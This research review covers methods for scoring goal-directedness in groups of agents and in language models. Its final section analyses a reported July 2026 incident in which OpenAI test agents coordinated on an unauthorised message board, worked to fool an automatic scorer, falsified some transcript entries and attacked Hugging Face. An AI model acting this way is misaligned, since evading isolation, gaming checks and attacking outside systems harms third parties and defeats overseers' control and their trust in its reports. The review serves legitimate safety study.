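A group that never makes a mistake, like the two rope-pullers, reveals less about its goals than one that makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Except in a problem with one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently, and perfectly optimal behaviour can't be used to tell them apart.

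Differences between reward functions that were harmless in one environment can matter when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the effects of actions differ even in a single state, two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. In an invented example, pulling a lever produces outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, while leaving it alone always gives a reward of 0.

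| Utility of A | Utility of B | Average at 50% A | Average at 51% A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 100 | −98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| −98 | 100 | 1 | −0.98 |

At first, pulling the lever is better than leaving it alone under all three utility functions, and to the same degree. After a change of one percentage point, leaving it alone is better under the third. A high score for U in one environment is therefore weak evidence about what the group will do in another, even if the group's goal stays the same.

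Skalse and Abate also study what happens when the assumed link between goals and behaviour is wrong. Their analysis concerns single agents, but groups add another way to get this link wrong. In the rope contest, each side wants to win, but both group models assume that all members share a utility function. The analyst therefore finds a preference for stalemate that neither side has.

### Can a score be objective?

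The pair with the rope scores 0.693, 1.386 or 0, depending on the supposed goal and the model, and all three figures are correct. Rajcic and Søgaard think that every measure of goal-directedness depends on such choices, so none can be called objective. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system would have even if nobody modelled it.

The argument starts from Dennett's position that success in prediction justifies attributing a goal. On that view, several different attributions can be justified at once, each in its own context. An analyst who treats the score as a measure of the system's one true goal has therefore abandoned the view that justified the score.

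Rajcic and Søgaard also don't think that looking inside a system solves the problem. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might search for cheese while being aware only that it wants something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, but the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the classifiers failed to extract the information. The weights do contain it, since they determine how a network performs, and one could usually identify a network's task by running it on both.

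Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on the observer's frame. They give an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. An analyst faces the same choice with every member of a group. If the boundary is drawn around member 1 alone, member 2, at the other end of the rope, is part of the environment, and member 1 tries to win. If the boundary is drawn around both, the pair appears to want a stalemate. Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them, though they mention usefulness for prediction as one possible principle.

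But a score can depend on an analyst's choices and still be exact once they are stated, just as a train's speed is exact once the frame of reference is stated. After the analyst has specified the members' options, what each one observes, the target variables and the model, MEG has one value that anyone can check. "This pair scores 0.693 for stillness under the single-planner model" is an objective claim, but it is a mistake to shorten it to "this pair wants stillness".

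Some of the choices are also less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest, because they depend on facts about how the members work, such as whether two members can see the same coin. The comparison with speed is limited, though, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but no rule converts a single-planner score into a separate-choice score. At best, an analyst can report the score under each reasonable set of choices. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this kind of practical use if analysts state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

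### Persistence and plasticity

Goals that fit the same record may predict different behaviour once something changes. The causal definition of collective agency relies on this, and there is a formal result in its favour for single agents. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can resolve much of the ambiguity in a softmax agent's reward function by watching it pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. (They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which excludes the trick with the lever.)

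The idea of disturbing a system to find its goal is older than these formal measures. Mid-twentieth-century philosophers of biology noticed that a homing torpedo returns to its course after a distraction and can reach its target from many starting points. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turn these two signs into numbers. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the number of all moves, and R is the share that would go towards the goal by chance. Random movement gives 0, and a system that always moves towards the goal gives 1. For plasticity, one plots the length of each path to the goal against its starting distance and fits a straight line. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of that line, so it equals 1 if the system always takes the shortest path.

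Lee and McShea applied both measures to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily towards one end. They checked each bacterium's position every half second. In one stretch of the channel, 14,510 of 27,803 moves went towards the higher concentration, which gives a persistence of 0.044. Most other stretches gave similar values. Plasticity was 0.714 for reaching one arbitrary finish line and 0.502 for another, farther up the channel.

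In the second demonstration, a person searched for a hidden heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Over 40 searches, 85 of the 120 moves (71%) made three to four grid units from the source went towards it, compared with 44% expected by chance. This gives a persistence of 0.478. The plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of starting distance added 5.7 steps to the search.

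The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse, so Lee and McShea suggest that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. They don't compare the two species, because the set-ups were too different. Some of the contrast may come from the methods. Lee and McShea included only the bacteria that reached the finish line during the recording, which favours short paths. For the person, they measured distance in a straight line but path length in steps along the grid. A source 3 units across and 4 units up is 5 units away in a straight line but takes at least 7 steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher could score below 1.

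The measures have no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, and the analyst has to know where the goal is. The measures also treat every path as independent, which is a serious limitation for groups. Lee and McShea acknowledge that interactions among the bacteria could matter and that the measures can't account for them.

One could still treat the state of the whole group as the thing that moves. In the rope example, a simple push is enough to distinguish two equal opponents from colleagues whose job is to keep the rope centred. If someone shoves the rope a metre to one side, the opponents will hold it in its new place, whereas the colleagues would bring it back.

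The drivers, however, would pass the same test. Suppose the second road closes for a day and then reopens, and the drivers switch back one at a time as each sees a faster route. Every switch brings the traffic closer to having everyone on the second road, and returning takes as many switches as there are displaced drivers. Persistence and plasticity towards that outcome are therefore both 1, the maximum, though no driver cares whether the others take the second road. Moving a group away from its usual state can show that it tends to return, but not that the state is a goal, because a by-product can be just as stable.

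### Changing what the members can achieve

A more informative test changes the consequences of the members' actions. If the first road is sped up to take half an hour, selfish drivers will split evenly between the two roads, and everyone will need half an hour. A group that wanted everyone on the second road would stay there. A group that wanted the lowest average time would send only a quarter of its drivers down the second road, for an average of 0.44 hours. The even split therefore rules out both goals.

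It doesn't rule out a group goal of minimising the potential, which also has its new minimum at an even split. To tell whether the drivers share that goal or are each pursuing their own, an investigator would need a game with more than one equilibrium. Members acting separately can get stuck at the worse equilibrium, like the pair with the bad convention, whereas a group trying to optimise the potential would move together to the better one.

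For the rope, it is enough to strengthen one member. Suppose member 1 now pulls twice as hard, and each member's utility is the speed at which the rope moves towards it. If both pull, the rope moves slowly towards member 1. Member 2 keeps pulling because resting would make it lose twice as fast. Two colleagues who wanted the rope to stay still would both rest. The table gives signed scores for two opponents, using the single-planner model for the pair. The opponents pull in both cases.

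| Scored as | Supposed goal | Equal strength | Member 1 twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Rope stays still | 0.693 | −0.288 |
| Pair | Rope moves towards member 1 | 0 | 0.102 |
| Pair | Sum of the members' utilities | 0 | 0 |
| Each member | Rope stays still | 0.693 | 0 |
| Each member | Rope moves its own way | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The score for stillness turns negative, because a pair that chose at random would now keep the rope in place more often than this pair does. Only the members' own goals explain the behaviour equally well before and after the change.

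The pair's small positive score for moving the rope towards member 1 might suggest another group goal. The investigator can test this in a separate trial by strengthening member 2 instead, which makes the rope move the other way. A utility function of the rope's speed would make both members pulling the best combination in all three contests only if it valued standing still and moving slowly in either direction equally. But those are the only possible outcomes in the contest between equals, so the function would not predict the pair's behaviour there.

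If a group fails this test, somebody may still have wanted the outcome. Suppose an engineer keeps a rope still by fixing a motor to each end and setting both to pull equally hard. If one motor becomes stronger, both will keep pulling and the rope will move, just as it does with the two opponents. The engineer wanted the rope to stay still, but the test would detect that goal only if the engineer noticed the change and could reset the motors.

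## Scoring groups of language-model agents

Researchers have measured the goal-directedness of single language models, but none of the studies described here measures it for a group of them. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the recent formal work on individual agents doesn't consider collective ones. They mention language-model agents as a possible application of their own definition, but tested it on simulated voters. To score a group of language models, an analyst would have to adapt the methods for single models and decide what the group can do and what counts as one of its actions.

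### Effort relative to ability

A language model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MEG treats both as weaker pursuit of the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

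GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average reward, R₀ is the average reward for random choices, and R_c is the highest average reward possible with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the analyst has underestimated the model's abilities.

The tasks involve stacking three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues tested how well the model can measure in a separate task, where it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The simulated builder's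 average result is R_c.

With four blocks, for example, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. A model that measures less well and could only reach 16.2 cm scores 1 for the same towers. (The two models are invented.)

In the other three tasks, the model has to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, it only has to say how to split them. In another, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. In the last, it has to both measure and build.

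In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway.

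Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. Neither performed perfectly on the building task with interruptions, but both did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when it had nothing else to do, yet did no better than the other models on the whole task, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far from what it could have built.

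The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If a model also holds back on the small task, the analyst will underestimate its abilities, and its goal-directedness score will be too high. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursue the goal in the prompt, not other goals they may have. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies, so the results provide little evidence about the reasoning models that developers now use as agents.

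### Recognising how a policy was made

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) scores a policy by estimating how it came about. One version of the score is the probability of getting the policy by optimising a randomly chosen reward function, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy estimates this ratio. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from optimisation, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

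In 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue that a policy had been optimised was that it less often chose actions that left it in the same state. Optimised policies also tended to keep more states within reach.

Xu and Rivera then made a related comparison using a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) of the answers to maths problems, and others on one random token per answer. They meant the single token to resemble a rare reward, which an agent can earn only by planning ahead. A classifier that used the copies' internal activations could also rank models trained on a different set of maths problems, scoring those trained on one token highest, those trained on ten lower, and those trained on all tokens lowest.

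This shows that the type of training has a detectable effect that carries over between datasets. The result is weak evidence about goals, because predicting one random token doesn't require planning any further ahead than predicting all of them. For groups, one could train some teams on a shared reward and others on separate rewards, then train a classifier to tell them apart. But a group that developed a goal by accident might not resemble either kind of team.

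Arghal and colleagues also used a single model's activations in the grid task to decode a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The same technique might show whether the members of a group represent the same outcome, but it wouldn't show whether they pursue it together.

### What a group is able to do

To apply the ability-relative score to a group, an analyst has to choose between the abilities of one member and the pooled abilities of all members, and the choice can change the conclusion. In the earlier example, three voters were each right 80% of the time but gave a single shared answer to half of the questions, so their majority was right 84.8% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the group averages 0.696 and random guessing averages 0.

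| Standard for the group's ability | Best average reward | Group's score |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 0.600 | 1.16 |
| Three members with independent errors | 0.792 | 0.88 |
| Three members with the errors they really share | 0.696 | 1.00 |

One member's ability is too low a standard for a group that combines its members' answers. Pooling three members' abilities as if their errors were independent sets the standard too high, so the group seems to be holding back although it does as well as it can with the answers it has. To calculate the last row, the analyst has to test all the members on the same questions and keep their answers together, because each member's accuracy alone isn't enough.

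Pooling also depends on communication. If one model measures a block and another builds the tower, the group may fail because the message was unclear, so the agents' ability to pass on information should be tested separately. Ten agents also have ten times the budget of one. Giving a single agent the same total budget would show how much of the group's advantage comes from extra work.

The models in Everitt and colleagues' tests measured less carefully when measuring was part of a larger task. In a group, every member's job is part of a larger task, so groups may fall well short of their pooled abilities even if each member does well when tested alone.

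### Actions, text and copies

MEG doesn't need a measure of ability, but it does need a list of possible actions. Ten agents with five options each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combined actions, which is too many to estimate how often the group takes each one by counting. Suppose the agents choose at random in 1,000 runs. They will probably never repeat a combination, so if the observed frequencies are treated as the true probabilities, the group will seem to use only 1,000 combinations. It will then seem predictable by ln 9,765,625 − ln 1,000 = 9.19 nats, when the true figure is zero. Estimating five probabilities for each agent separately is much easier, but it leaves out any dependence between the agents.

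Language-model agents produce text instead of choosing among five options, but scoring the text itself would be a mistake. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token message has a maximum score of 1,082 nats, compared with 1.61 for a choice among five options. If each token of ordinary prose carries about 3 nats of information, a utility function that favours ordinary prose would score about 780 nats. Nearly any group of language models would then seem to have a strong goal of writing normally. The messages are also the group's own actions, so they are unsuitable as target variables for the same reason that a mouse's movements are.

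The analyst therefore has to sort what the agents do into a few categories, such as working on their own task, helping another agent or stopping, and then estimate how likely each is. A model's next-token probabilities are little help. Arghal and colleagues found that once a model has reasoned its way to a move, the probability of that move is close to 1, even if the model would have reasoned differently on another attempt. They instead ran the model repeatedly on each grid and counted its moves. For a group, the analyst would have to run the whole group repeatedly.

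Copies of one model have the same weights and often the same prompt, which can make their choices match, as the hidden coin did for two members. Suppose a prompt has two wordings, each used half the time, and two copies always get the same one. Each copy chooses A 90% of the time with one wording and B 90% of the time with the other. If the log omits the wording, each copy seems to choose at random, yet the two match 82% of the time. For the goal of matching, the pair scores 0.222 under the single-planner model and each copy scores zero. If the log includes the wording, each copy scores 0.368, more than the pair.

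One way to check why agents agree is to rerun each one alone, with its original inputs and fresh randomness. Suppose the copies match 82% of the time. If the agents originally matched at the same rate, their weights and prompts are enough to explain the agreement. If they originally matched every time, something is missing from the log, such as a shared random seed or another way of communicating. Repeating the check without the other agents' messages would show how much the messages contributed.

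### A procedure for a small group

These points suggest a way to score a group of perhaps ten agents. It combines methods from earlier sections and is a proposal, not a published method.

Before the first run, the analyst writes down the outcomes that might be goals and the categories of action. The outcomes should be results of the task, such as how many tests a finished program passes or how much money is left. An analyst who chooses outcomes after seeing the behaviour can nearly always find some that fit it. During each run, the analyst records every message and everything that two or more agents share, including prompts, files, model versions and random seeds.

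The analyst then fits several models to the same runs, treating the group as one agent, as several agents with a common goal, as several agents with their own goals, or as devices that follow fixed rules. Incentives should vary across the runs, for example by rewarding each agent for its own result in some and for the group's total in others. For language models, an incentive is usually a sentence in the prompt, which an agent may ignore or disbelieve. The agents' written reasoning can help show whether they took it into account.

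Finally, the analyst compares how well the fitted models predict runs that were not used for fitting. This penalises models that fit chance behaviour. For example, an infinite β fits any single run of a randomly moving mouse, but it gives the opposite move zero probability, and the mouse has an even chance of making that move on the next run. The analyst should hold back whole runs, because steps within a run depend on the same messages. Holding back every run with one set of incentives would be a harder and more informative test.

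The workload grows quickly. Four sets of incentives, with 30 runs of ten agents for each, would produce 1,200 transcripts. Short tasks would keep this manageable, but someone would still have to sort the actions into categories. If a language model does the sorting, people need to check a sample by hand.

### The Hugging Face incident

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues considered whether a group of AI agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that its members lack. A single model may be safer because it can't plan far ahead or remember for long, but a group might overcome those limits. AI agents may also form a larger agent more easily than organisms do, because they are better able to share information and copy themselves. Hammond and colleagues called this discussion quite speculative. They cited a swarm of termite-inspired robots that builds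 large structures without central coordination, but knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

A much closer case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research nonprofit METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

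The incident supports the concern about capabilities. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, so the work could continue after its own run ended. Some experiments required an agent to end its own run, so only the others could use the results. But the group didn't achieve its main aim in the period studied, and Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

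It is less clear that the group had a goal of its own. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as specified, and they shared the aim of getting the automatic scorer to pass their work anyway. A general method for doing this would have helped all of them, so even an agent that cared only about its own task had a reason to work on the method.

The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack are similarly ambiguous. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions to their own task or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. A language model classified the motives, and an agent could have several. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. In a short summary of the same name, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

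Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes two outside observers. Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, was struck by how much the agents focused on collective efforts rather than individual goals. David Rein, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the report, described a "complex mini-society of AIs". A society can achieve a great deal without being a single agent, so Rein's description fits the motives above at least as well as it fits a single group agent.

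MEG would have trouble with this case because the agents were wrong about their situation. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had within hours of starting the board. If an analyst scored the group on passing tasks in the real environment, most of its work over the following days would look like a mistake. The analyst would have to model the environment as the agents believed it to be, or score the group on a more immediate goal, such as learning how the scorer worked.

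The evidence is also costly to interpret. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyse them with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and copies of it had taken part in the incident. The researchers believe they had a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. The agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently always as small tests.

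### One group goal or many copies of one goal

At least four accounts fit the broad outline of the incident. Each agent may have wanted its own task to pass, or each may have wanted as many tasks as possible to pass. The group may have acted like a single planner with that second goal. Or the agents may simply have done what other agents asked. The table gives each account's predictions for three invented experiments.

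| Situation | Own task | As many passes as possible | Single planner | Does as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping costs an agent 0.1 expected passes and gives the others 0.3 | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps if asked |
| Helping costs an agent 0.5 expected passes and gives the others 0.3 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Helps if asked |
| A better plan works only if everyone switches to it | May not switch | May not switch | All switch | Switches if asked |

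Some agents risked their own tasks for the group, but this is weaker evidence against pure self-interest than it seems, because many of them thought they had little to lose. They had already seen a forbidden answer and believed the scorer would fail them anyway. An agent with no chance of passing gives up nothing by helping, so a slight preference for helping, or a request, would be enough to make it help. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective", and then tried to delay. Another abandoned its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. An agent that wanted as many agents as possible to pass might have done the same if it expected the others to gain little.

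The agents usually shared their discoveries even when this didn't help with their own task, which is better evidence against pure self-interest. Wijk and colleagues also didn't notice any agents leaving the useful work to others. But a researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and the agents may have taken messages on the board as instructions. An experimenter could test this by sending agents requests that would help nobody.

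The case for a single planner is weaker. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it. Yet agents duplicated one another's efforts and interfered with shared files, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the attack malicious.

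More than 90% of the 533 established agents on the board at the time quickly joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same model, so each could have reacted to the same news in the same way without any group decision. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense, and suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies with similar tasks.

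All eleven main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early on July 12, and activity then dropped. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much the others depended on the coordinators. An experimenter could test this by stopping only the coordinators and seeing whether the rest continued, chose new coordinators or went back to their own tasks.

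Even the third experiment in the table might not distinguish a single planner from copies with a common goal. A copy may expect the others to reason exactly as it does, and switch to the better plan because it expects them to switch too. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents interacting with copies of themselves may require a different notion of rationality. Replacing some copies with a different model that has the same instructions and similar abilities would help test this. If the group then stopped switching together, its coordination probably depended on the members being copies.
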